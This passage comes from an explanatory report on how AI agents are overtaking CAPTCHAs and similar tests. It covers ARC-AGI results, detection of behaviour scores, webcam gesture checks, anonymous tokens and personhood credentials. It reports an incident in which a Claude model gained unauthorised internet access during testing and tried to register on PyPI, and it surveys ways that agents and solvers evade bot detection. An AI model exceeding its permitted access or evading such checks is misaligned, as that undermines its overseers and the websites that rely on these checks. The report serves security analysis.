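Fehrensen and Hubler (2026), in *Breaking Darknet CAPTCHAs with general purpose LLM*, found a similar split between knowing and doing. Working at Bern University of Applied Sciences, they collected puzzles from darknet sites. These sites cannot easily record mouse movements because visitors often switch off JavaScript to avoid tracking, so their puzzles check only the answer. The study used only ten puzzles of each type.

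In one type of puzzle, the visitor must click inside the only broken ring among several coloured ones. Grok 4.20 in one case correctly identified the broken ring as the cyan one in the lower centre, but gave coordinates too far from it to pass. It solved one of the ten puzzles, and GPT-4o solved two. Their clicks landed about 100 pixels from the target on average, while the test allowed 30. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all ten, and its clicks were usually within a few pixels of the target.

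In another type of puzzle, the visitor turns a disc until it lines up with the picture around it. The disc has eight possible positions, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. GPT-4o and Grok got one in ten right, and Gemini got five or seven, depending on how much reasoning it used. When the researchers showed the models all eight positions and asked which looked right, scores rose to between five and eight out of ten. The models could often recognise the correct alignment but were poor at working out how far to turn the disc.

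The models recognised insects well, but even on those puzzles Grok without reasoning gave the right squares in only one out of ten. It once described an insect as being in the middle row on the left, which is square 4, but answered 5. With reasoning switched on, it got nine out of ten right.

These weaknesses would not protect a website, because conventional image-processing software handles this kind of geometry easily. A program with no AI model solved all ten ring puzzles and all ten rotation puzzles, taking six thousandths of a second for each rotation puzzle. When the researchers let GPT-4o and Grok call this program, both models also solved all twenty.

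Sun and colleagues found that their agent still had trouble with exact counting, precise positions and angles, and clicking in a fixed order, while adding more objects to a picture was unlikely to hold it up for long. They present this as guidance for harder CAPTCHAs, but a designer who chose precise angles because language models are bad at them might end up with a puzzle that image software could have solved years ago. A puzzle more elaborate than the simple darknet ones might defeat such software, but a designer would have to test this by measuring the pass rate for the best combination of tools an attacker can put together.

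### Two reports from September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an account of security incidents in which its Claude Mythos 5 model gained unauthorised access to the internet during testing. Capelouto (2026) reported in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, an article for the news site Semafor, that the model tried to open an account on PyPI, an online index of Python software, and a CAPTCHA stumped it. The record of the model's reasoning is 1,022 pages long.

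Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes a description of a model attempting a CAPTCHA that required it to find the shape that did not match the others. The model repeatedly went over the same images and reconsidered its conclusions until the challenge expired. At another point, it had trouble recognising that the CAPTCHA had opened in a new window.

Schneier, a security researcher, contrasts this with unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game by Neal Agarwal that parodies CAPTCHAs. "It's hard to know what to believe right now," he writes.

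The two stories can both be true, because they concern different models and different puzzles. Each is a single case, so neither can be used to calculate a pass rate. The game is also a poor measure of the gap between people and machines, because players can learn its rules by trial and error and many of its levels are hard for people. One reader of Schneier's post was stuck on level 4. If the reports are right, GPT-6 Astra did something many people would give up on, but the reports don't include how many attempts it needed.

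The Mythos 5 episode suggests that time limits may still help. HLL allowed up to 20 minutes for each puzzle in June. In October, GPT-5.5 took an average of 112 seconds with SolveBind and 167 seconds with MobileAgent. A one-minute limit would probably stop many of those attempts, but it would also shut out slower people and would work only until agents got faster.

### How long a new gap lasts

In 2011, researchers counted a text CAPTCHA as broken if a program could solve it at least 1% of the time. By that standard, every set of puzzles described here was already broken when it was published. GPT-5.2 passed even the Next-Gen puzzles 5.9% of the time. A more generous measure is how long a set lasts before the best published agent passes more than half of its attempts.

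| Puzzles | Best agent at publication | Best agent later | Time to pass half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open CaptchaWorld, May 2025 | 40.0% | 80–100% on some types, February 2026 | At most nine months, for those types |
| Next-Gen, February 2026 | 5.9% | No later scores found | Unknown |
| HLL, answer only, June 2026 | 90.0% | – | None |
| HLL, with action checks, June 2026 | 45.0% | 80.0%, October 2026 | At most four months |

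On this evidence, agents take about four to nine months to start passing a new kind of puzzle more often than they fail it. The time could be shorter, because agents may have crossed the halfway mark some time before anyone tested them again. Some text CAPTCHAs had similarly short lives, such as Yahoo's crowded letters, which lasted seven months at most. But Microsoft's arcs lasted about three years, and none of the new puzzles has yet lasted that long.

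The estimate rests on two cases. In both, agents already passed at least 40% of the time at the start, so they had little further to go. Agents started at a much lower pass rate on the Next-Gen puzzles, which might therefore last much longer. Those puzzles might equally have become solvable within weeks by a model that nobody has tried on them.

These are also published research puzzles that no attacker has had a financial reason to solve. On a busy website, they would attract people who build solvers for a living and should stop working sooner, though the site could probably make them last longer by keeping them private and changing them whenever pass rates rose. The studies also don't show how quickly the gap between people and machines closed, because nobody retested people on the older puzzles and HLL has no human scores.

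Sun and colleagues recommend that websites rotate their puzzle generators and retire any kind that current agents can solve. A service that keeps 27 kinds in use, each lasting four to nine months, would have to introduce between 36 and 81 new kinds a year. More examples of an old kind would not count, because they would only give a learning attacker more training data. Each new kind would have to defeat current models and still be easy for people who had never seen it before. Liu and colleagues found 27 kinds that met their own version of these criteria in early 2026, but they do not say how many candidates they rejected.

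## ARC-AGI, a benchmark of puzzles people find easy

AI researchers also measure progress with tasks that people find easy and machines fail. One well-known collection is ARC-AGI (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence). François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first version in 2019, and the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation now runs the benchmark and holds competitions. Solving its puzzles doesn't get anyone into a website, so its history shows how quickly machines catch up with people on a test that no attacker is trying to get past.

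### Puzzles that nobody can study for

Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually two to five. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is a made-up example, smaller than most real ones, with letters for colours and dots for empty squares:

```
Example 1          Example 2          Test
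R . .    . . .     . G .    . . .     B . .
. . . →  . . .     . . . →  . G .     . . R →  ?
. . B    R . B     . R .    . R .     . G .
```

Coloured squares fall until they reach the bottom or land on another square, so the answer has B, G and R side by side in the bottom row.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a particular task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can reach any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet instead defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. Every ARC-AGI puzzle therefore has its own rule, so that memorised answers are useless, and solving it takes only very basic knowledge, such as counting, symmetry and the fact that objects persist. The puzzles also have to be easy for ordinary people, because if people failed them too, we could learn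 nothing from a machine's failure about what people have and machines lack.

### From grids to games

The best entry in the first competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the hidden puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the entries that year together solved 49%, mostly by trying huge numbers of possible rules. A method that involves very little of what Chollet meant by intelligence could therefore solve about half the puzzles. Language models grew more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but the best score rose only to about 34%. It reached 55.5% in the 2024 competition, with programs that adapted themselves to each puzzle while solving it. That December, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 76% at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88% at $20,000.

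ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but combined several rules in each puzzle. In one, the test-taker has to crop the picture to a frame, resize the shapes inside it, and fit them into matching holes. The released version of o3 scored 53% on the first set of puzzles and 3% on these.

In March 2026 the Foundation replaced the grid puzzles with simple video games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that players get no instructions and no stated goal. They have to find out what the buttons do, guess what counts as winning, and complete a series of levels. A machine's score for each completed level is

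level score = (h ÷ a)²

where a is the number of actions the machine took and h is roughly the median for people who completed the level on their first try. If people need 10 actions and the machine takes 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a small bonus for beating people on one level can offset a weaker result on another. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

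The latest scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which covers results up to 20 November 2026, and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | November 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Design | One rule per puzzle | Several interacting rules | Games without instructions |
| Human results | Two people scored 97% and 98% | 407 people tested; 66% of attempts at the final puzzles succeeded | 486 people tested; at least two of ten finished each game |
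| Time people took | About 30 seconds | 2.7 minutes on average | 7.4 minutes (median) |
| Best machine score near launch | 20% (2020) | 3.0% | 0.50% |
| Best score, November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100%, or 81.2% in the standard set-up |
| Reported cost | $200 per puzzle for 76%, $20,000 for 88% (2024) | $0.20 per puzzle for 24%, about $30 for 54% (2025) | About $340 per game for 99.9% (2026) |
| Time until a machine scored 50% | 5 years | About 8 months | 5 months |
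| Time until a machine scored 85% | 5 years | At most 15 months | 5 months, or not yet in the standard set-up |

### How easy the puzzles are for people

Machine scores at launch fell from 20% to 3% to 0.5% across the three versions, but people also did worse, and the gap narrowed from about 77 points on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 to 63 points on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. Part of the drop in human scores may come from the choice of people, since two testers can easily be better than the public. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles certainly take longer to solve, though, and the games take longer still. Designers of text CAPTCHAs had similarly kept machines out with changes that made the tests harder for people to read.

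The Foundation kept a game if at least two of its ten testers finished it, though for many games six or more did. Its statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore does not mean that a typical person can solve them all. A typical person would also score below 100% on the scale used for machines. Someone who completed every level but took 1.4 times as many actions as the human baseline would score 51%.

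### Five months from 0.5% to 99.9%

Most of the gap on ARC-AGI-3 closed within eight weeks. In May 2026, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic still scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. The best score was 7.8% on 9 July, 30% on 24 July, and 99.9% on 2 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. A website that relied on a test like this and checked it in the spring would have seen no warning in the trend.

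Part of the jump came from a change in the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two set-ups. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. With a provider adapter, it also keeps its internal reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses long histories. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, at a total cost of $26,098, and 99.9% with the adapter, for $18,817. The adapter was cheaper because the model did not have to keep repeating the same reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none.

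The headline comparison between 7.8% in July and 99.9% in September therefore uses scores from two different set-ups. But the article's title exaggerates, because the standard score also rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in the same eight weeks. In late July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that similar settings tripled the older model GPT-5.6's score. Tripling 7.8% gives about 23%, so the new model made most of the difference.

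ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand and used that shorthand to plan its moves.

### What an attacker would have paid

A model can close the gap with people on a benchmark at any price, but someone attacking a CAPTCHA cares about the cost per pass. For the o3 preview in December 2024, each pass cost about $260 in the cheaper run and $22,700 in the other, for puzzles that take a person half a minute. At those prices, ARC-AGI-1 would still have worked as a CAPTCHA against o3, though not against services that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs.

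Costs have since fallen a long way. The winner of the 2025 competition solved 24% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at 20 cents per puzzle attempted, or 83 cents per correct answer. In December 2026 Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists a computing budget of $50 per 120 puzzles for competition entries, so each of Chen's correct answers cost at most about 46 cents. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, built on a freely available language model, that scored 87% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes this score to many small improvements, none of them decisive.

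People would still be cheaper. If they earned 25 cents an hour, roughly what CAPTCHA workers earned in 2010, and matched the speed and accuracy of the Foundation's testers, a correct answer to an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle would cost about 1.5 cents.

### Hidden puzzles and public prizes

The organisers can protect their test in ways that a website cannot. Competition entries run for at most 12 hours on computers without internet access, so an entrant cannot copy the hidden puzzles or hire people to solve them. In 2025 entrants saw their scores on 120 hidden puzzles during the contest, but their scores on another 120, kept secret until the end, decided the winner. A website has to show its CAPTCHAs to any visitor and reveal at once whether the visitor passed.

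Even scores alone can leak information about hidden puzzles. The first four competitions all used the same 100 hidden puzzles, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that entrants received about 10,000 scores on them. An entrant who keeps every change that raises the score will gradually fit the program to those 100 puzzles without seeing them.

Hiding the puzzles also does not stop a model from learning what they are like. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. Salman and Bicakci's CAPTCHA solver did something close to this when it labelled its own training pictures. The organisers suspect that something like this happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI. When they gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle as bare numbers, its reasoning referred to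 the colours the benchmark assigns to those numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor ARC. ARC Prize (2025) could not tell whether companies had trained on such puzzles deliberately, or how much it had helped.

The Foundation therefore published only 25 ARC-AGI-3 games, kept 110 hidden, and made the hidden ones harder and deliberately different. This revealed that some programs worked only on familiar games. With software that Duke University researchers had designed around three public games, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

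In July 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported a score of 99% on the public games using the team's own software, while the record on the hidden games was 7.8%. GPT-5.6 scored 95.4% on the public games with the software and 13.3% without it, so the software explains most of the difference and the choice of games much less.

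Astra scored 99.9% on hidden games, but companies could in principle have seen those games, because the Foundation tests commercial models over the internet. Leaks are less likely to explain the competition results, which come from a separate, more tightly guarded set. The best offline entry scored 72.56% on that set, according to Faisal.

Many people are trying to beat ARC-AGI, although it has no attackers as CAPTCHAs do. The 2026 competitions offered $2 million in prizes and drew 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all quoted ARC scores when they released models in 2025. Winners must publish their code to collect their prizes, so a good method spreads faster than it would among criminals. How fast these gaps closed is therefore a poor guide to what happens to a test that nobody cares about.

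The organisers can also tolerate more machine success than a website can. They reserve the grand prize for scores of 85% or more, whereas researchers counted a text CAPTCHA as broken at 1%. The first recorded results for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 were already above 1%, and ARC-AGI-3 passed it within four months. The Foundation did set a limit of one win per 10,000 tries for random play on a level, which is as strict as Microsoft's 2005 target for CAPTCHAs. It exempted the easy opening levels, one of which random play wins once in 355 tries.

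### Whether something is still missing

In December 2024 Chollet said that artificial general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. On this view, AI still lacks something that people have as long as the Foundation can produce another version of the benchmark. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper drew that conclusion in the spring of 2026, saying that machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce major innovations were well out of reach.

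Machines have reached a score of 50% on each version faster than on the last, taking five years on the first, about eight months on the second and five months on the third. The big drop came after the first version, and most of its five years passed before models could reason at length. The difference between eight months and five is less certain because the two scores measure different things. The last two versions lasted about as long as the recent puzzles designed to stop AI agents, which agents took four to nine months to start passing half the time.

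Chollet predicted only that people would eventually run out of such tasks, so short-lived gaps do not refute him. But when gaps close quickly, we can infer less from one that is still open. In July 2026 The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called that model's score of 7.8% "scandalous", and eight weeks later the model's successor had a nearly perfect score. A low score may reflect a limitation that the next model, or a better way of storing a model's reasoning, will remove.

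High scores need the same caution. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the benchmark may measure skill at one type of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. If so, a score of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 is mainly evidence of skill at coloured-grid puzzles.

New versions also take a long time to make. Chollet and colleagues began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021, more than three years before its release. For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation tested 414 candidate games, kept 135, and paid testers at least $56,000 in attendance fees alone. Since September 2026, the best models in their best set-up have not been far behind people on any version of the benchmark.

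Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027 and will contain tasks that require new ideas. Ordinary people may not find these tasks easy. If most people fail them too, the new version will not measure the gap between people and machines that the first three were built around.

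## Behaviour scores, hand gestures and anonymous tokens

When programs can do whatever a website asks of its visitors, the website needs something other than ability to decide whom to admit. The replacements for ability tests rely on things that an honest visitor already has and an attacker cannot cheaply get in bulk. Behaviour scores rely on a browser with a believable history, Google's hand-gesture check relies on a live hand in front of a camera, and anonymous tokens rely on an account, a subscription or the fact of being a person.

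### Scores instead of puzzles

reCAPTCHA v3 asks visitors to do nothing. It collects signals in the background and gives the website a score between 0.0 and 1.0 for each session, with 0.5 as the usual pass mark. The website can then block a visitor with a low score or ask for a further check. Ousat and colleagues searched 350,174 landing pages of popular websites for four bot defences and found at least one on 35,786 of them. Of these, 67% had reCAPTCHA v3 and 25% had v2, the version with image grids. The search missed defences that appear only on login or payment pages, but it suggests that scores have become more common than puzzles.

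Some of the signals concern the device, such as the type of browser and the network it connects from, and others concern behaviour. According to Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, bots often type at an unnaturally even speed, make no corrections, and click with perfect precision. These behavioural signals, like the action checks added to some puzzles, separate people from programs by their habits, and an attacker can train a program to imitate human habits.

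Ousat and colleagues describe two earlier attacks on behaviour scores. Akrout and colleagues trained a program to move the mouse as a person would, and in a simplified setting it earned a passing score 97.4% of the time. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used the reCAPTCHA v3 score itself as the reward in training, and after months of practice their program evaded detection up to 99.6% of the time. Anyone can put reCAPTCHA v3 on their own website and read the scores it gives their program, so attackers can use the defence to grade their practice attempts, much as they can with image grids.

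### Tests by companies that sell detectors

Roundtable sells a bot detector called Proof of Human and benchmarked it against four competitors. It ran 150 sessions per detector with three kinds of bot: simple scripts, tools that take over a person's real browser, and AI agents. Each kind did five tasks, such as filling in a sign-up form or reviewing a product, ten times per detector. Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%, and Roundtable's own product came first. FingerprintJS Pro and Cloudflare's Turnstile, which rely mainly on device and network signals, came last.

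Roundtable does not break these totals down by type of bot, so we can't tell which bots got through. A detector that caught every simple script and missed everything else would have scored 33%, the lowest rate in the benchmark. Roundtable's explanation fits this pattern, since device checks can recognise a fake browser but an AI agent often uses a real one. In one example, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent filled in the sign-up form and got past reCAPTCHA v3.

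The benchmark is weak evidence about which product to buy. Roundtable designed the test that its own product won, and it did not measure how often detectors wrongly flag legitimate people (false positives), so a detector that flagged every visitor would have scored 100%. The benchmark also overstates hCaptcha's performance, because Roundtable counted a bot as caught if hCaptcha showed it a puzzle and it did not solve it. Many agents refused to attempt the puzzles, though most could solve them easily when they tried. Nobody adjusted the bots to evade a particular detector, as a serious attacker would.

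A second company, Resemble AI, reported an even larger difference in November 2026. In its test, six existing tools missed at least 85% of agents, while its own new product, RAD-S1, caught at least 98.8% (Rijo, 2026, *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*). The company did not give the sample size or the rate of false positives. Suppose a shop has 9,000 visits from people and 1,000 from agents. If the product caught 98.8% of the agents and wrongly flagged 5% of the people, it would stop 988 agents and 450 customers. The shop might be better off without it, depending on what the agents were doing.

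### A browser with a past

Ousat and colleagues found that the seven solving services that had passed every trial of reCAPTCHA v2 passed v3 only 23% of the time on average. Unlike v2, v3 has no puzzle for a service to answer.

The researchers then ran eight AI agents in various browsers on their own test websites. reCAPTCHA's results depended heavily on whether the agent used genuine Chrome with stored data from earlier use and a well-established Google account. Agents it had rejected passed once they had such a browser, with no change to the AI model. Turnstile's results depended more on how the agent's software controlled the browser, which attackers can also change. United Nations University describes free tools that alter dozens of signals in Chromium, the open-source browser Chrome is built on, to make an automated session look like a person's.

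Ousat and colleagues argue that this weakness is built into invisible checks. An ordinary person must be able to supply the signals without effort, so an attacker can supply them too. In their tests, reCAPTCHA v3 added no measurable cost to further attempts once an agent had the trusted browser.

This argument is convincing for a single session, but an attacker might not be able to do the same thing ten thousand times a day. An account that suddenly signed up for thousands of websites would look odd, and Google could lower its score. A large attacker would therefore need many accounts with a believable history, and the price of those accounts would set the cost per pass.

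The same signals count against some honest visitors. People who use a private window, a VPN or a browser that resists tracking give a detector little information. Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, complains that the better people protect their privacy, the more they look like bots and the more block pages and CAPTCHAs they see.

### A hand in front of the camera

In June 2026 Google began a limited test of a new reCAPTCHA check. The browser asks for permission to use the camera, and the visitor waves or holds up an open palm. According to Google Cloud's *Hand gesture verification*, the software analyses one or more short videos and extracts the positions of 21 points on the hand. Google says it deletes the videos after the check, records no sound and never links the videos to anyone's identity. It also says its general privacy policy covers how it stores the information it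 collects, which leaves some doubt about what happens to the positions of the 21 points.

Within days, testers passed the check without a live person. Tom's Hardware's *Google testing controversial webcam-based reCAPTCHA that asks for a hand scan* reports that they fed a stock photograph of a hand to the browser through OBS Virtual Camera, a program that presents any picture or video as if it came from a webcam. They had to reposition the picture a few times, but they needed neither AI nor a moving image, and a short script could repeat the whole procedure. The report gives no success rate.

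Google could make the photograph useless by asking for an unpredictable series of movements, but an AI-generated video could follow the instructions. The underlying weakness is that the website receives only data from the visitor's computer, which an attacker controls. In 2024, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues warned that AI could imitate the poses examiners ask for on live video calls. A camera that cryptographically signed its pictures would be harder to fake, but the website would then have to trust the camera's manufacturer, and visitors with other cameras would need another way in.

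Google Cloud says that people who cannot make the gestures will still get visual and audio challenges. An attacker can request those too, so even a perfect gesture check would be no stronger than the puzzles it is supposed to replace.

### How an anonymous token works

A website can also let somebody else vouch for a visitor. Under a proposal called Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT, a website that knows something about a visitor that an attacker could not easily fake thousands of times can recommend the visitor to other websites without revealing who the visitor is. Cloudflare announced the proposal on 22 June 2026 together with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and the online-shop company Shopify.

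Mozilla argues that a reliable limit on how much each visitor does would be enough to control abuse by bots, because that abuse depends on scale. Websites wouldn't need to know whether a visitor is human. The limit has to be tied to something scarce, or an attacker will return under a new identity. Earlier proposals used the visitor's device. Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, depend on Apple hardware. Google's Web Environment Integrity, abandoned in 2023, would have verified the visitor's browser and operating system. Mozilla objects that such schemes let manufacturers decide which software can use the web. PACT would also accept subscriptions, phone numbers and accounts in good standing.

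The Mozilla design has four steps:

1. A site that already knows the visitor, which the designers call an Anchor, gives the visitor's browser a small batch of tokens called Endorsements. A VPN company could do this for its subscribers, for example.
2. When the visitor reaches a new site, the browser hands an Endorsement to that site's Moderator, which enforces its limits. The site can be its own Moderator or share one with other sites. The Moderator learns that one of the Anchors it trusts issued the Endorsement, but not which one.
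3. The Moderator gives the browser a Credential that contains a hidden counter.
4. At each visit, the browser proves that the counter is high enough. The Moderator raises or lowers it according to how the visitor behaves, without seeing its value. To cut off an abuser, it declines to return an updated Credential.

The tokens are anonymous because the issuer signs them without seeing them. In a method known as blind RSA, the issuer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. The browser picks a random number m for the token and a second random number r to disguise it. It sends m × r^e, and the issuer raises this to the power d:

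(m × r^e)^d = m^d × r

All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by N. The browser then divides by r, which leaves m^d, a valid signature on m. Another website can later check m and its signature against the issuer's public numbers, but even the issuer cannot tell which visitor received them. PACT's designers have not fixed the details of their cryptography, and the counter in step 4 requires a newer method, Anonymous Credit Tokens.

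Hiding the Anchor takes further work. If a website learned that an Endorsement came from a dating site, it would know that the visitor had an account there, and a list of several Anchors could identify the visitor as reliably as a name would. But when the Anchor is hidden, a Moderator cannot tell a strong one from a weak one, so it must give every newcomer the same initial access. Mozilla concedes that in practice the weakest Anchor determines how much access that is.

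An attacker will therefore look for the cheapest Anchor a site accepts:

cost per visit = price of an account ÷ (Endorsements per account × visits per Credential)

Suppose each account yields ten Endorsements and each Credential allows 100 visits. If the cheapest Anchor is a free service whose accounts sell for $8 per 1,000, as Gmail accounts once did, a visit costs 0.0008 cents, less than a hundredth of what the cheapest CAPTCHA-solving services charged per answer in 2010. If the site accepts only subscriptions that cost $5, a visit costs 0.5 cents. Cutting abusers off after ten visits would multiply either cost by ten.

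Mozilla proposes to deal with weak Anchors by measuring how much abuse comes through each one. Browsers would send encrypted reports that reveal only totals, and a Moderator could drop an Anchor with a bad record. This should work against an Anchor that mostly serves abusers, but a large email provider with a million honest users and a few thousand accounts for sale would be harder to drop.

### Who gets left out of PACT

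Visitors without an Endorsement would fall back on CAPTCHAs, a new account or a login through another service. Mozilla presents this as an advantage, because nobody would be worse off than today. But attackers could use the same alternatives, and could buy CAPTCHA answers from solving services.

Prosopo's *Private Access Control Tokens (PACT)* (2026) makes this point at length. Rejecting every visitor without a token would shut out legitimate ones, and admitting them all would leave a website with its bot problem. Prosopo sells software for judging such visitors, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the logic is sound. Cloudflare appears to agree, since it launched Precursor, a product that analyses mouse movement and other behaviour, alongside PACT.

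Prosopo also expects the scheme to exclude people on Linux computers or the anonymous Tor network, because their devices cannot prove what software they run. This objection applies more to Apple's scheme than to Mozilla's design, under which a Linux user with a paid VPN could get Endorsements as easily as anyone else. Apple's lack of support is a more serious problem, because unless Apple joins, people who use its Safari browser may still see CAPTCHAs, and websites will have to keep them.

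The proposal also leaves open who may issue tokens. Mozilla's design lets each site choose its Moderator and each Moderator choose its Anchors, so that a newcomer would not need permission from a dominant company. But most websites may accept whatever list Cloudflare or a browser maker supplies. Prosopo compares this with the certification of secure websites, where workable rules took about two decades to develop. Public logs helped there, but nobody can keep a public log of individual tokens that the issuer never saw.

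PACT was not yet in use at the end of July, according to *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026), and The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* found no timetable for it. In August, Microsoft began testing a related feature in an experimental version of Edge. According to Prosopo, someone who has just solved a CAPTCHA on one participating site can skip it on another.

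### One credential per person

PACT limits what each account or subscription can do, but one person may have several. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter limit. An issuer would give each person at most one credential. A government, for example, could give one to everyone with a tax number. The holder could then prove to a website that they are a person who has not already used the credential there, without revealing anything else. The holder would have a different pseudonym on each website, and the websites and the issuer could not link these pseudonyms, even if they worked together.

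A single issuer would have too much power, so Adler and colleagues prefer several, each limited to one credential per person. With five issuers, nobody could have more than five credentials. An attacker who wanted 10,000 accounts on a site that allowed one account per credential would need the credentials of at least 2,000 people.

The proposal rests on the researchers' belief that AI could not pass as a person offline or break the best cryptography. In late 2026 robots could do some factory work, but none could walk up to a counter and be taken for a human applicant. That limit protects a credential only if somebody meets the applicant. Adler and colleagues would let an issuer accept a passport as evidence, because its holder had to complete in-person steps to get it. They also warn that AI can fake a selfie of someone holding an identity document. An issuer that relied on such pictures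 would again be using a test that programs can pass.

The second assumption now looks less safe than it did. Adler and colleagues wrote that neither people nor AI had an efficient way to solve certain mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers. By late 2026 AI had found new attacks on some cryptographic schemes, although no published attack had broken the main standards in use. Anyone who broke an issuer's signature scheme could forge as many personhood credentials as they liked, so an issuer needs to be able to replace its cryptography quickly and reissue every credential when it does.

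### Renting a person

An attacker can avoid both obstacles by paying someone for a genuine credential. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if a website sets no limit on how often a credential can be used. People would verify accounts one after another and hand them to AI agents, much as workers at CAPTCHA-solving services pass on answers.

Something like this has already happened with earlier systems. World, formerly Worldcoin, scans people's irises and gives each person one digital identity. CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges* repeated a report that buyers in China were paying as little as $30 for scans of people in Cambodia, Kenya and other countries. CovertSwarm, a security company, cites a 2025 paper in a Stanford law journal that found a black market in World IDs. The paper also found evidence that operators of Idena,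 a rival system, controlled other people's verified accounts from registration.

A $30 identity costs 30,000 times as much as a 0.1-cent CAPTCHA answer. A spammer who earns 0.2 cents per account would have to open 15,000 accounts with it to break even, which is impossible if each website allows only one account per identity. A ticket reseller who makes $5 a ticket would need to sell only six, so a credential that allowed two tickets per concert would recover its cost at the third concert. Personhood credentials would therefore stop much more abuse than CAPTCHAs do, but an attacker whose business is profitable enough could still afford them.

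The designers have several ways to make credentials harder to sell or lend. Adler and colleagues want credentials to expire, or their holders to prove themselves again at intervals. Worldcoin said in a blog post quoted by The Block that people could reclaim an identity by having their eyes scanned again, which makes buying one risky, but it admitted that such precautions were not complete protection. For PACT's counters, Schlesinger points out in *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* that only one request can use a token at a time, so a thousand bots could not share one at once. A willing seller can still renew a credential whenever the buyer asks, but the buyer has to keep paying, which raises the price.

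### People without credentials

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, and refugees often struggle to get or keep one. If websites require credentials that depend on government papers, these people will lose access to services that a CAPTCHA would have let them use. The designers reply that websites can make credentials optional and that issuers can use other evidence, such as biometrics or the word of people who already have credentials. They also point out that 3.3 billion people lack an official digital identity for online transactions, and a personhood credential might be easier to get. An easier credential would help only if issuers made a point of reaching those people.

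A hostile government could also withhold credentials from its critics, or people could come to distrust speech without a credential. Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers, auditing them independently and storing as little information as possible. These measures protect people from an issuer that wants to know what they do online, but do less for someone whom every available issuer refuses.

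False positives would also do more damage. If a website wrongly bans someone today, they can open a new account, but personhood credentials are designed to prevent that. Bans would work against honest people as well as abusers, so a website that uses the credentials needs a working appeals process.

OpenAI employees helped write the paper, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company behind World. The paper discloses this and states that it does not endorse any particular system. Its case doesn't depend on iris scans, but AI companies stand to gain if websites respond to the spread of AI agents with credentials instead of bans.

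### From "human" to "wanted"

Automated systems now make about 58% of requests for web pages, according to Cloudflare. Many of these requests come from assistants shopping or looking something up for a person, so a shop that blocks them may lose a sale. Manic observes that websites never used to have to separate "is this a person?" from "is this agent allowed?" TechSpot (2026) similarly describes PACT as a check on whether a visitor should be welcomed.

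Under PACT, an agent could use its owner's Credentials, so that its behaviour would count against the owner's limits. The company that runs an agent could also become an Anchor and vouch for it, and each site would decide whether to trust that company. World took a similar approach in March 2026 with AgentKit, which, according to Biometric Update, lets agents act on behalf of people World has verified. Adler and colleagues had already suggested this use, and said a website could suspend an owner's right to send agents if an agent caused harm and the owner did nothing about it.

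This makes the gap between human and machine pass rates largely irrelevant when a website decides whom to admit. A website may want to admit a well-behaved shopping agent that would fail every CAPTCHA, and it doesn't want human spammers. But tokens identify only the agents whose operators want them identified, so the website still has to rely on scores and puzzles for every other visitor.

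## Detectors of AI-written text

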